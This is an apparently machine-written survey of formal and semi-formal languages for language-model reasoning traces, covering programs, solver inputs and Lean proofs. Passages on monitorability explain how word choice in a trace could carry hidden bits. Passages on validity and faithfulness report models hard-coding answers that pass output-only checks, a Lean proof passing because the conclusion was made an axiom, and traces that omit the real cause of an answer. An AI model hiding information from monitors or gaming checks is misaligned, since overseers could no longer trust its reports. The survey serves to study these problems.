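# Formal and Semi-Formal Languages for AI Reasoning Traces

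## What a reasoning trace is and how it can be made formal

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between receiving a problem and giving its answer. A language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Having the model write a trace first has become a standard way to get better answers. Traces are usually in English, but some researchers have tried replacing the English with languages that a computer can process exactly: programs and solver inputs, the languages of proof assistants, step languages with typed fields, and planning languages.

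A model might be asked for the fewest trips a van needs to deliver three parcels weighing 12, 7 and 9 kg if it can carry 20 kg at a time. It might write that the parcels weigh 28 kg together, which is more than 20, so one trip is not enough; that 12 + 7 = 19, which fits; and that the 9 kg parcel can go on a second trip. The trace is everything the model writes before giving its answer of two trips.

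A reasoning trace is different from the summary a company shows its users and from a call to an outside tool. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) make these distinctions in *Position* and add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not show the raw traces of their production models. They prefer the term "derivational trace" because "reasoning" invites people to see human thought in text that may only help the model reach an answer. The objection has some force, but the definition above does not assume that a trace records anything, which is a question to test.

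### Why models write traces, and why in English

Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. The number of layers limits how many calculations the model can do in sequence before it produces the next token. According to the theory in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a model that writes a trace of T intermediate tokens can get past this limit and perform up to T serial steps before it answers.

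The tokens make this possible by serving as memory. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe generation as one function M that the computer applies again and again to a growing sequence:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

Here S₀ is the user's question, M(Sₖ) is the next token, and ⊕ means adding that token to the end of the sequence. Only the sequence carries information from one round to the next. They compare the model to a person in a room with a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to the board each time. This person would write down intermediate results, might do several sums mentally before writing one number, and might use private abbreviations. An observer who read the board as ordinary English could easily misunderstand it.

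Researchers disagree about why the extra tokens in a reasoning trace help. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) sets out two accounts. The first is that the content helps, because the model can use the facts and intermediate values it has written. The second is that the tokens help mainly by giving the model more computation. The difference matters to anyone who wants to replace English with a terser language. A compact formal line can replace a long sentence if the benefit comes from the content, but shortening the trace loses some of the benefit if it comes from the added computation.

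A reasoning trace doesn't have to be in English, or in any human language. Models write traces in human language because they first learn from enormous amounts of human text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that this training leaves them with a "natural language prior", a tendency to use the trace much as people use language. Training data for reasoning is most abundant in English, as Jinnai (2026) explains in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*. Two of the most widely used open collections of traces, OpenThoughts3 and the first release of NVIDIA's Nemotron post-training data, are in English only, according to *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026). Most models therefore reason mainly in English whatever the language of the question. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports partial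 exceptions, such as Chinese and Russian for some Qwen3 models.

Developers also influence the language in which traces are written. Kambhampati and colleagues recount that R1-Zero, a model built by the Chinese company DeepSeek, mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and that DeepSeek trained the released version, R1, on additional data partly to reduce the mixing. Training a model to write in a formal language would be a further step of the same kind, though for some formal languages, such as those of proof assistants, there is much less existing text to learn from.

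### What is wrong with English

No program can fully check a trace written in English. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) observes that, for this reason, researchers rarely test the validity of such traces directly. To check the sentence "the first two just fit", a program would have to work out which two, what they fit into and by how much. Another language model can guess all of this, usually well, but it does not apply fixed rules.

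The usual training methods do nothing to close the gap, because they reward a correct answer in the proper format and ignore the steps. A model can therefore learn to write poor steps that still end in a correct answer. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, point out that such training is particularly unsuitable for mathematics, where a correct result with a faulty proof does not count.

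The other complaint is that wording can carry hidden information. "12 and 7 make 19" and "7 plus 12 is 19" mean the same to a reader, but a writer who had agreed on a code could use the choice between them to pass on one bit. Thirty such choices would be enough to pick out one message among about a billion. More generally, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, treat a text as having hidden content when one reader can act on information in it that a similarly capable reader without the code cannot.

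A trace can be misleading without anyone intending it. Levy and colleagues give the example of a procedure that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42), each from the ones before. It would work equally well if it added 10 to every value before storing it and subtracted 10 before using it. Someone who read the stored 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 as the computed values would get every one wrong. Korbak and colleagues think that people can, by default, understand the traces of current models, but that further training could make those traces harder to understand.

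A formal language leaves fewer ways to write the same thing, but still more than one. The van can make its two trips in either order, or it can carry the 7 and 9 kg parcels together (16 kg) and the 12 kg parcel alone. A program that checks loads against the limit would accept any of these plans.

### From free prose to formal languages

A formal language has a grammar and meaning exact enough for a program to process every sentence. A checker is a program that accepts or rejects a trace by fixed rules. It may be an interpreter, which runs a program; a solver, which looks for values that satisfy a set of constraints; a plan validator, which applies a list of actions in order and tests whether each is possible; or the kernel of a proof assistant, a small program that checks every inference in a proof.

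Many languages fall between this and prose. A semi-formal language has a fixed structure but allows some free text. For example, the remark that the first two parcels just fit could become a record with a step number, a list of the earlier facts it uses, the claim 12 + 7 = 19, and a comment in English on why the sum matters. A program can check the sum and confirm that the earlier facts exist, but it cannot check the comment. In a fully formal version, the step is just 12 + 7 ≤ 20, with no comment.

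Some trace languages are semi-formal by design. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) alternates English explanations with deductions that a solver can check, on the grounds that models deduce better in natural language while formal steps suit exact verification. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) has a program recompute the arithmetic and has the model fit other inferences into a short list of patterns, such as "if x = y and y = z, then x = z". When no pattern fits, the model can fall back on an unstructured step, and a language model audits what a program cannot check. Traces in the same semi-formal language can therefore differ a good deal in how much a program has checked, depending on how often they use the fallback.

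A fully formal language can be simple. The proof language NDL, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou use, is fully formal, and its whole description fits in a short prompt. By contrast, Zhong and colleagues complain that proof assistants such as Lean require expert-level syntax and much effort for each domain. But NDL is narrower in scope than Lean. Arkoudas and Batzoglou use it for propositional logic, whereas Lean can express most of mathematics.

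### Native traces, translated traces and certificates

The same formal language can enter the process at different points, and what a successful check establishes depends on which.

A native trace is one that the model writes in the formal language as it works. Puduppully and colleagues study models that solve artificial school problems about nested quantities (how many organs there are in a salt marsh, for example) in a rigid style: "Define Manatee's Ileum as w; so w = 18." Their checker verifies that each name was defined earlier, that each step uses exactly the quantities it should, that the arithmetic is right, and that the trace ends with the quantity in the question. The checker reads the same text that the model had in its context when it produced the answer. The drawback is that the model has to reason in the formal language, even if that makes the problem harder to solve.

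A translated trace starts out in English, and a program, usually another language model, converts it afterwards. The original model can reason without the constraints of a formal language, but the checker examines a text that this model never used. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) classify the ways translation can go wrong in *FaithformBench*. In silent correction, a false step becomes a correct formal statement. For example, if the trace says "a > b and b > c, so c > a" and the translator writes a > c as the conclusion, the checker will accept the step and the mistake will go undetected. In error induction, a correct step becomes a false formal statement. In semantic drift, a true step stays true or a false one stays false, but the formal statement is about something else. Zhong and colleagues try to guard against convenient translations by having one model formalize the problem without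 seeing the trace, before a second model translates the steps. This keeps the trace from influencing the formal problem statement, but the second model can still correct a faulty step while translating it.

A certificate is a formal object that the model produces after reasoning freely, to show that its answer is right. For the parcels, it could consist of the plan {12, 7}, {9}, which shows that two trips are enough, and the inequality 28 > 20, which shows that one is not. Anybody can check both without knowing how the model found them. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies the idea to software agents. A model proposes an action, and a small deterministic program allows it only if its formal preconditions and postconditions hold. A certificate may be enough for someone who needs only a correct answer, but it gives almost no evidence about the reasoning, since the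 model could have guessed first and looked for the proof later.

Evidence about one arrangement does not carry over to the others. Translated traces may have a high pass rate because the translator corrected mistakes, and certificates can have a high pass rate even if the English trace is full of mistakes. Some systems are hard to classify. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediates*, have the model reason in English and also write structured steps for a prover to verify, which comes close to a certificate. They warn that the verified steps may not cover all of the reasoning, so a trace can pass with a gap in it.

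### Validity, translation fidelity and causal faithfulness

A trace is valid if every step obeys the checker's rules, so validity is relative to those rules. The checker that Puduppully and colleagues use checks which quantities a step combines but not which operation it applies, so a trace that adds where it should multiply can pass and still end in a wrong answer.

Translation fidelity means that the formal statement has the same meaning as the original question. It matters whenever a question arrives in English, even for native traces, because someone or something has to translate the question into the formal language. Suppose a model reads the van's limit as a limit on each parcel. All three parcels weigh less than 20 kg, so they can all go at once, and the model answers "one". Every step passes, so the trace is valid even though the translation is wrong. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026),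 in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, show a more blatant case, in which a Lean proof passes because the desired conclusion is one of the axioms.

A trace can also translate the problem faithfully but contain a false step. A model may state the problem correctly, write 12 + 9 = 20, load those two parcels, send the 7 kg parcel on a second trip and answer "two". The answer is right, but the checker should reject the trace because 12 + 9 is 21.

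Fidelity is harder to determine than validity because one English sentence usually has several acceptable formal versions. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) considers all the formalizations that competent mathematicians would accept, and counts a candidate as a match if it is provably equivalent to one of them, even if the notation differs. People must still decide which formalizations are acceptable, because a kernel cannot.

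Causal faithfulness is the property that the model's answer depends on the trace in the way the trace sets out. The literature often uses "faithful" for both this and translation fidelity, which causes much confusion. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes causal faithfulness as a path from prompt to trace to answer, with no direct path from prompt to answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) also compares, within the trace, the earlier steps that a model actually relies on with those that would logically justify the next step.

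In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) break the idea into four requirements: each step should matter to the answer, the answer should depend on the reasoning, the trace should include every critical cause, and the steps should follow correct standards of reasoning. They relax the last requirement because a model can reason badly and still describe its reasoning accurately. They illustrate the second with a triangle whose sides are 5, 12 and 13 cm. If the prompt contains a false hint that the sides add up to 32, a model may work through the geometry correctly, then copy 32 into its last line without mentioning the hint.

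The failure can be harder to see in the parcel example. Suppose the prompt mentions that the job took two trips last week. The model takes its answer, "two", from that remark and then writes the correct derivation, with the total of 28 kg and the load of 19 kg. The trace is valid and its translation is faithful, but the model would still answer "two" no matter which line of the trace someone changed.

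Suppose instead that a model adds the three weights, gets 18, concludes that everything fits and answers "one". If correcting the sum to 28 changes the answer to "two", the trace was causally faithful although it was invalid. This invalid trace is more useful for finding the source of an error than the valid one that leaves out the cause of the answer.

The size of the problem also matters. Korbak and colleagues expect models to depend on their traces when a task needs more serial steps than the network can carry out without writing anything down. A problem with three parcels probably does not need that many, so a model might answer it correctly without a trace, and even a flawless trace would be weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

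## Writing the trace as a program or solver input

Language models learn from large amounts of program code as well as prose, so they already write some formal languages fluently. In late 2022, two research groups separately proposed having models write their traces as Python programs and having a computer do the calculation. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced the now-common name program-of-thought, while *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) called its version program-aided language models. In a related approach, the model states only the conditions that an answer must meet, and a solver searches for an answer that meets them.

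### Program-of-thought step by step

A PAL prompt contains a few worked examples, each a question followed by Python code, and then the new question. The examples leave out the final answers because the model only has to write the program. An interpreter then runs that program, and the output becomes the answer. The code can include English steps as comments, which the interpreter skips. For example, the comment "Roger started with 5 tennis balls" appears above the line `tennis_balls = 5`. On school maths problems, Gao and colleagues found that the comments brought no further benefit, so they kept only the code, with descriptive variable names.

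For the parcels, a model might write this:

```python
from itertools import product

parcels = [12, 7, 9]    # weights in kg
limit = 20              # kg the van can carry on one trip

def fits(plan, trips):  # plan lists the trip that carries each parcel
    return all(sum(w for w, t in zip(parcels, plan) if t == k) <= limit
               for k in range(trips))

trips = 1
while not any(fits(p, trips) for p in product(range(trips), repeat=3)):
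    trips += 1
print(trips)
```

The function `fits` adds up the weight on each trip and compares it with the limit. The loop first tries one trip, but the only possible plan puts 28 kg in the van, which is over the limit. It then tries two trips and finds a plan that works, so the program prints 2. The model doesn't have to calculate 28 or 19 itself.

That makes little difference with three parcels, but errors accumulate in longer calculations. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has a $0.9^{50}$ chance, or about half of one percent, of getting fifty in a row right. A program can do all fifty in a short loop. Programs can also call libraries, such as SymPy for solving equations, to do things that models of the time could hardly do in prose.

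To see how much of the benefit came from arithmetic, Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, with a random integer of up to seven digits. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, solved 66% of the original problems with English traces but less than a quarter of the altered ones. When it wrote programs instead, its score fell only from 72% to 61%. The researchers examined 25 cases, and in 16 of them the English reasoning was nearly identical for the small and the large numbers, so the model had mostly picked the same steps and then miscalculated.

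Accurate arithmetic explains only part of the advantage of programs over English traces. When Chen and colleagues added a calculator to the English traces, the score on GSM8K rose only from 63.1% to 65.4%, against 71.6% for programs. They attribute the small gain to the rigid way the calculator had to correct text the model had already written. They also found that replacing the programs' descriptive variable names with a, b and c lowered the score from 71.6% to 60.2%, and that asking for one equation instead of a series of steps lowered it to 45.8%. The computer did the arithmetic in each case, so the names and intermediate steps must have helped the model write the right program, much as English steps help it find an answer.

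Elaborate code is not necessarily better. In *When Do Program-of-Thought Works for Reasoning?*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained versions of LLaMA on code solutions of low, medium and high complexity. The medium-complexity solutions helped most, though the difference was small for the largest model.

The result most often associated with program-of-thought comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested Codex on seven sets of maths and finance questions. Its average score was 56.7% with English traces and 68.9% with programs. The gain was about 20 points on two of the finance sets, where the figures often run into the millions. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because Codex made many arithmetic slips and, unlike current models, did not reason at length before answering.

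### Stating constraints and leaving the search to a solver

The Python program above is imperative, meaning it lists the steps for finding an answer. A declarative program states what counts as an answer and leaves the search to a solver. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) uses the declarative approach because people solve many logic puzzles by making hypotheses, splitting into cases and eliminating possibilities, and this reasoning is awkward to write as a sequence of commands. In this system, a model translates the question into a symbolic language, a solver works on the translation, and either a fixed rule or a model turns the result back into English.

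Z3, a solver from Microsoft, decides whether any values make a set of logical and arithmetical statements true together. Models usually write for it through its Python library. The parcel problem then looks like this:

```python
from z3 import Ints, If, Solver

def possible(trips):
    a, b, c = Ints("a b c")    # trips for the 12, 7 and 9 kg parcels
    s = Solver()
    for p in (a, b, c):
        s.add(p >= 1, p <= trips)
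    for k in range(1, trips + 1):
        s.add(If(a == k, 12, 0) + If(b == k, 7, 0) + If(c == k, 9, 0) <= 20)
    return s.check()

print(possible(1), possible(2))
```

The `s.add` lines state the constraints that every parcel goes on one of the available trips and that no trip carries more than 20 kg. The code does not describe how to search for a plan. The output `unsat sat` means that no plan with one trip meets the constraints, but at least one plan with two trips does. Z3 will also return such a plan on request, for example a = 1, b = 1, c = 2.

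When the question is whether a conclusion follows from some facts, first-order logic is often a better fit. This is a language for statements about all or some of the things in a domain. In an example that Pan and colleagues give, Karen watches every popular Netflix show, downloads a Netflix show if and only if she watches it, and has not downloaded *Black Mirror*, which is a Netflix show. Is *Black Mirror* popular? GPT-4 translated the first two facts as

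$$\forall x\,(\mathit{NetflixShow}(x) \land \mathit{Popular}(x) \rightarrow \mathit{BingeWatch}(\mathit{karen}, x))$$

$$\forall x\,(\mathit{NetflixShow}(x) \land \mathit{BingeWatch}(\mathit{karen}, x) \leftrightarrow \mathit{Download}(\mathit{karen}, x))$$

Prover9, an automatic theorem prover, can work backwards from these formulas. Karen did not download the show, so she did not watch it. The show is therefore not popular, and the answer is "false". Prover9 classifies a conclusion as true, false or unknown given the premises. Pan and colleagues also use Pyke, which chains facts and if-then rules, and python-constraint, which handles puzzles where each variable has a short list of possible values.

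The second formula is slightly stronger than the English. It implies that everything Karen downloads is a Netflix show, so she could not download a song. This is harmless here, but it could cause a wrong answer to a different question about Karen, and Prover9 could not detect the problem.

### What a successful run establishes

If a Python program runs without an error, the interpreter has established that the code is executable and that this output is what it produces. It has not established that the program models the question. Here is another program for the parcels:

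```python
import math
print(math.ceil((12 + 7 + 9) / 20))
```

The program divides the total weight by the limit, rounds up and prints 2, which is correct. For three parcels of 11 kg each, the same method would also give 2, but the job takes three trips because no two of them fit in the van together. Neither the run nor its correct answer reveals the mistake, but a person who knows what the van is for can see it in the code.

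A solver establishes more, but only about the constraints it receives. "Sat" means that some assignment meets them all, and anyone can confirm this by substituting the values. "Unsat" means that no assignment does, which is a strong result, but accepting it requires either trust in the solver or a proof from it. If the model leaves out the 20 kg limit, Z3 will report "sat" for a single trip. Similarly, Prover9 can establish that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises match the question. If the premises contradict one another, it can prove anything.

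Chen and colleagues examined 198 questions about financial reports on which their method failed. In 47% the program took a wrong value from the report, in 33% the calculation was wrong, and in 15% both were. They judged the answers to the remaining 5% to be right after all. More recent models make similar errors. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) had models write Python or Z3 code for scheduling, travel planning and logic puzzles, and examined 80 programs by hand. Most of the errors of meaning were misstated constraints, such as a start time used as an end time. These made up 95% of such errors for one model, Qwen3.

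Many systems send the solver's error message back to the model and let it try again. This helps with programs that crash, and often with constraints that have no solution because the model wrote them wrongly. It cannot help when the solver returns a wrong plan, because there is no error message. In early results from Pan and colleagues on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, 79.9% of GPT-4's translations ran at the first attempt, and error messages raised that to 85.8%. But the share of running translations that gave the right answer stayed at about 80%.

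Models have more trouble writing code that runs in Z3 than in ordinary Python, probably because they have seen less Z3 code. *Know Your Limits* (2026), which tests models on legal reasoning, reports that one model often mixed Z3's Python library with SMT-LIB, a separate input language for such solvers, and that others confused types or variable scope. The paper also gives a good reason to run the solver rather than have the model predict its output. Models sometimes declared that a statement followed from a text or contradicted it when the solver, given the formal version, found neither. In other cases the solver classified the statement correctly and the models did not, because they overlooked a constraint in the formal version.

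### When the model has already solved the problem in English

In 2022 the program was the trace, but a current reasoning model usually writes a long English trace first and the program afterwards, so the program is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) studied 2,000 cases in which three models wrote programs for scheduling problems, logic puzzles and a block-stacking task. The prompt told the models to formalize the problem and let the program solve it, but in 85% of the English traces they tried out or eliminated possible values, usually until they had a complete answer. These passages took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. It is as if a model wrote that 12 and 7 make 19, so two trips are enough, and then wrote a program to calculate the number of trips.

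Most of the programs did not use this work and computed the answer again, but 163 of the 1,791 that ran (9%) reused at least part of it. Some of these fixed a few decisions in advance or ordered their search to reach the answer the model already had. The worst 47 only printed an answer, like a parcel program that consists of `print(2)`. Such a program runs without error, and if the English answer was right, it passes any test that checks only the output. When the English answer was wrong, none of the 19 hard-coded programs gave a correct result, compared with 32% of the 84 programs that did their own search.

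A model writing Python has to design the search, and this seems to lead it to search in the trace itself. On meeting-planning problems, searching made up 38% of the trace before a Python program and about 18% before a Z3 program. This favours writing constraints for Z3, but models have more trouble with Z3's library.

Telling models not to solve the problem in advance reduced the behaviour by only about a quarter. Hiding the numbers worked much better. Amonkar and colleagues replaced each value in the question with a placeholder and supplied the real values only when the program ran. In the parcel problem, the model would read that the parcels weigh W1, W2 and W3 and that the van can carry L, then write a program that takes these four values as input. Without the values, it cannot work out the answer in English or write a program that just prints it. In tests of two models on two scheduling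 tasks, this removed 97% of the tokens spent on premature solving, with no loss of accuracy. The method requires questions whose values can be separated cleanly from their structure, which is possible for the parcel problem but not for most legal texts. The study also leaves out the leading closed models because the researchers could not get their raw traces.

A strong model does not always gain from writing code. In the earlier comparison by Amonkar and colleagues, solving the problem directly was more accurate in 15 of 24 combinations of model and dataset.

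### Code as the working medium of agents

The main change since 2022 is that models now use code to take actions as well as to compute answers. PAL ran a single program once to get an answer. In CodeAct, a 2024 framework, the model writes code, reads the result and then writes more, and it also uses the code to operate external tools. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, describe a progression from PAL and program-of-thought through CodeAct to today's coding agents. In these systems, the code is part of the trace, and each run of it is a tool call.

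In 2025, AI and software companies began to recommend this arrangement for agents in general. Usually, a model requests one tool call at a time and reads each result. Cloudflare's *Code Mode* instead describes turning the tools into a programming library and asking the model to write code that uses it. The company found that agents could handle more tools and more complex ones, and suggests this is because models have seen an enormous amount of real code in training but only a small number of contrived tool calls. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* makes a similar case, mostly to reduce costs. In its example, an agent that looks up only the tool descriptions it needs uses 2,000 tokens instead of 150,000.

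Anthropic now offers this as a feature for developers who use its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, Claude writes a Python script, which runs in an isolated container. When the script reaches a tool call, it pauses until the developer's system supplies the result. The results go to the script, and the model receives only what the script prints at the end. For example, one script can make 20 queries to check 20 employees' travel spending and return the few names that are over budget, whereas the older method would have put thousands of expense items in the model's context.

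The savings depend on the task. On a test with 75 project-management tools, Anthropic measured about 38% fewer input tokens with no change in accuracy. On a customer-service test where each turn needs only one or two calls in sequence, scores were also unchanged, but the cost rose by about 8%. Yang and colleagues also found mixed savings when they restricted two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, to a single tool that runs code. The agents' task completion rates stayed within three percentage points of their previous levels. Costs fell significantly in two of four combinations of agent and task type, by 20% and 25%, and did not change significantly in the other two. In these tests, working in code was often cheaper, but there is little sign that it made the agents more capable.

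This arrangement makes a trace harder to check because the tool results never enter the text that the model reads. The trace alone does not show what the script received, so an auditor would also need the container's records. Running the code also verifies less for an action than for a calculation. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) points out that an interpreter can often verify a calculation directly, but an action takes place in an environment that the agent sees only in part and that may change in the meantime, and the action can fail without raising an error. For example, a script that sends out the van with the right parcels may run to the end even if nobody loaded them.

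Generated programs can also be unsafe to run. Chen and colleagues worried that one might delete files, so they allowed imports only from a fixed set of modules. This was reasonable for maths questions, but an agent that manages files or sends messages needs the access they blocked. Anthropic therefore calls for isolated environments, resource limits and monitoring, all of which add to the overhead of using code.

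### Which tasks suit code

Code is a good choice when the steps are exact and the difficulty lies in carrying them out, as in arithmetic, sorting and counting. Finding the five customers with the highest revenue takes one line of Python, while a model working in prose would have to compare the figures one by one. Code is also good for keeping track of a changing state, such as which penguins remain in a table after someone adds and removes a few, or which object is to the right of the stress ball in a row. *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (2024) found several benchmark tasks that code solves every time, but also found that code was not always better than prose on tasks a program could solve, since the model still has to write the right program.

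Vague categories are harder to encode. One of the PAL examples asks how many vegetables are in a list that includes potatoes, a cabbage, some tables and three fridges. The model decides which items are vegetables and writes them into the program with their quantities. The interpreter checks only the addition, which is the easy step. If the list included tomatoes or mushrooms, the total would depend on whether the model counted them as vegetables, and that judgement would appear in the code as a fact.

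There may be no usable program for judging humour, sarcasm or style. *Chain of Code* (2023) gives the example of counting the sarcastic remarks in an essay. A model can easily write the loop that counts, but it can't write a working `detect_sarcasm` function because there would be too many special cases. The paper has the interpreter run the lines it can and the model supply the results of the rest. Weir, Khalifa and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reason via Program Generation, Emulation, and Search*, train models to do this with programs in which some functions are named but not implemented, and apply it to tasks such as commonsense reasoning and moral decisions. Such a trace looks like code but is only semi-formal, because the interpreter can confirm the count given the model's verdict on each remark but can't check the verdicts themselves.

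Models that are free to choose seem to divide the work roughly this way. In *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) let models mix English and Python over several turns and examined the traces of one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its reasoning was about 80% code on logic-grid puzzles, 20% on competition maths and 10% on a task that asks for words as unrelated as possible, and it rarely used code for reading comprehension. On another task, writing a paragraph whose sentences end with given words, the model drafted the paragraph in English, used code to compare each sentence's last word with the list, found a mistake and corrected the draft. It did not use code to judge whether the paragraph read well.

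## Writing the trace in a proof assistant

Prover9 and Z3 search for a proof or a solution on their own. A proof assistant checks a proof that a person or a model has written, and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. Proof assistants include Isabelle, Coq, HOL Light and Lean, which most recent AI work uses. Hundreds of people have contributed to Mathlib, Lean's main library, which covers much of algebra, analysis, topology and number theory. A model that writes in Lean can use any theorem in Mathlib without proving it again.

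### Statements as types and proofs as programs

Most programming languages sort values into types. The number 20 has the type of whole numbers, and a function that takes a whole number and returns text has a type that records both the input type and the output type. A compiler can use the types to reject a program that, for example, multiplies a name by 3.

Lean applies the same mechanism to mathematics. A statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a program of that type. Logicians call this the Curry-Howard correspondence. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, explains it through the rule for using an "if... then" statement:

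$$\frac{f : A \to B \qquad p : A}{f\,p : B}$$

A programmer reads this to mean that if f is a function from A to B and p is a value of type A, then applying f to p gives a value of type B. A logician reads it as the rule that B follows from "if A then B" together with A. Both describe the same operation, so a program that checks types can also check logic.

Other statements work similarly. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "not A" is a function that would turn any proof of A into a proof of `False`, a statement that has no proof.

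People and models rarely write these programs directly. They write tactics, which are commands that build the program piece by piece. Lean turns the tactics into a single program, the proof term, and passes it to the kernel. The kernel is small and checks only that the proof term has the type the theorem states. As Aryal points out, the kernel never receives the tactics.

### The parcel problem in Lean

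The claim that two trips are enough for the three parcels, and one is not, could look like this:

```lean
theorem fewest_trips :
    (12 + 7 ≤ 20 ∧ 9 ≤ 20) ∧ ¬ (12 + 7 + 9 ≤ 20) := by
  constructor
  · constructor
    · decide    -- the 12 and 7 kg parcels fit together
    · decide    -- the 9 kg parcel fits by itself
  · intro h     -- suppose all three fit together
    omega       -- 28 ≤ 20 is impossible
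```

Everything between the name and `:=` is the statement, in which ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The word `by` introduces the tactics. The tactic `constructor` splits an "and" into two goals, and the code uses it twice because the left half of the statement is itself an "and". The tactic `decide` does the calculation for each of the two small inequalities. Text after `--` is a comment.

The last goal is to show that the three parcels do not fit together. The tactic `intro h` assumes that they do and names this assumption h. Lean then displays the following proof state, which lists what the proof may use and, after the ⊢ sign, what remains to be shown:

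```
h : 12 + 7 + 9 ≤ 20
⊢ False
```

The tactic `omega`, a procedure for whole-number arithmetic, finds the contradiction. The finished proof term is a pair, `⟨⟨p, q⟩, fun h => r⟩`. Its left part is another pair, the proofs p and q that the two loads fit, and its right part is a function from the assumption h to a contradiction r. The kernel checks that each part has the type the statement requires. A bug in `omega` could make a proof fail but could not make a false theorem pass, because the kernel would still have to accept r.

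If a model wrote the false claim `12 + 9 ≤ 20` in the statement, `decide` would fail. A person still has to judge whether the theorem translates the problem faithfully, since it does not mention a van or trips. The theorem also already contains the answer, the plan {12, 7}, {9}, which someone had to find without Lean before writing the first line.

The tactics are also less detailed than the proof. The line `omega` stands for a chain of inferences that appears only in the proof term, so a reader of the file learns that the arithmetic works out but not how. This hardly matters for 28 ≤ 20, but `omega` could also stand for a much longer calculation.

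### Planning in English, proving in Lean

Most systems that prove theorems in Lean also use a lot of English. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, builds its proofs a step at a time. A language model receives the current proof state and the steps so far, and proposes one or more tactics. Lean runs them, and the search continues from the new state. According to *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025), the model first reasons in a hidden English trace, whose length the system adjusts to the goal, and then writes Lean tactics with English comments among them. The model cannot see the hidden trace at later steps, so the comments serve as notes to itself.

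Early in training, the developers forced the model to write these comments. Later, the comments stayed in nearly all of its output with reinforcement learning alone, and the developers take this as confirmation that the comments help the search. That is plausible, but the comments could also have persisted because they did no harm. Running the system with and without them would be a more direct test.

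The team also observed that showing the model its earlier steps made it less likely to go in circles. In principle, the model needs only the current proof state, because what remains to be proved does not depend on how the search got there. But a proof state contains only the available facts and the goal, not a plan, and English comments are one place to keep one.

For harder theorems, Aristotle begins with a whole proof in English. A model breaks this proof into lemmas, which are intermediate results with short proofs, and translates the statement of each lemma into Lean. The search then tries to prove them. If the main theorem still can't be proved, the model revises the list based on which lemmas the search has proved. The method improves results even though the English proofs typically have gaps and some of the translated lemmas are wrong. A false lemma wastes time, but it does not end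 up in the finished proof because Lean will not accept a proof of it.

LEAP (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google and the University of California, Los Angeles, writes a draft in English before every attempt in Lean. It uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model with no special training as a prover. The model writes an informal proof, translates it into Lean and uses the compiler's error messages to revise it. If this fails, the model drafts a plan in English that reduces the theorem to smaller lemmas, then turns the plan into a Lean sketch. The sketch proves the theorem assuming the lemmas are true, and marks each missing proof with the placeholder `sorry`. Once Lean accepts the sketch, LEAP tries to prove each lemma in the same way.

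Lean cannot check whether such a plan makes progress, so a sketch that reduces a theorem to a restatement of itself would compile. LEAP therefore uses a language model to judge whether the lemmas are relevant and easier than the original goal, and abandons unpromising plans. The system solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a North American contest for undergraduates, whereas the same model solved none when it had to write each proof in one piece, even with 128 attempts per problem.

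That comparison does not isolate the effect of English, because LEAP also adds compiler feedback and a memory of proved lemmas. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. The researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a set of tools for Lean and ran it on the same 12 problems with and without a tool that writes proofs in English. The agent solved 4 problems without the tool and 11 with it. For the last problem, the researchers had a separate agent work on the hardest lemma, starting from an English hint by GPT-5.2. Some of the gain from 4 to 11 may not come from English, because the tool also brought in a second model, Gemini 3 Pro, which could revise its solution up to 20 times.

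Lean can also improve the English plan. When a lemma would not compile, the Numina agent sometimes found that a step of its plan was wrong or needed another assumption, and it rewrote the plan. During a longer project with two human experts, it also found and changed some false formal statements. These changes are useful, but someone has to check that the new statements still express what the mathematicians wanted to prove.

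### Which language suits discovery

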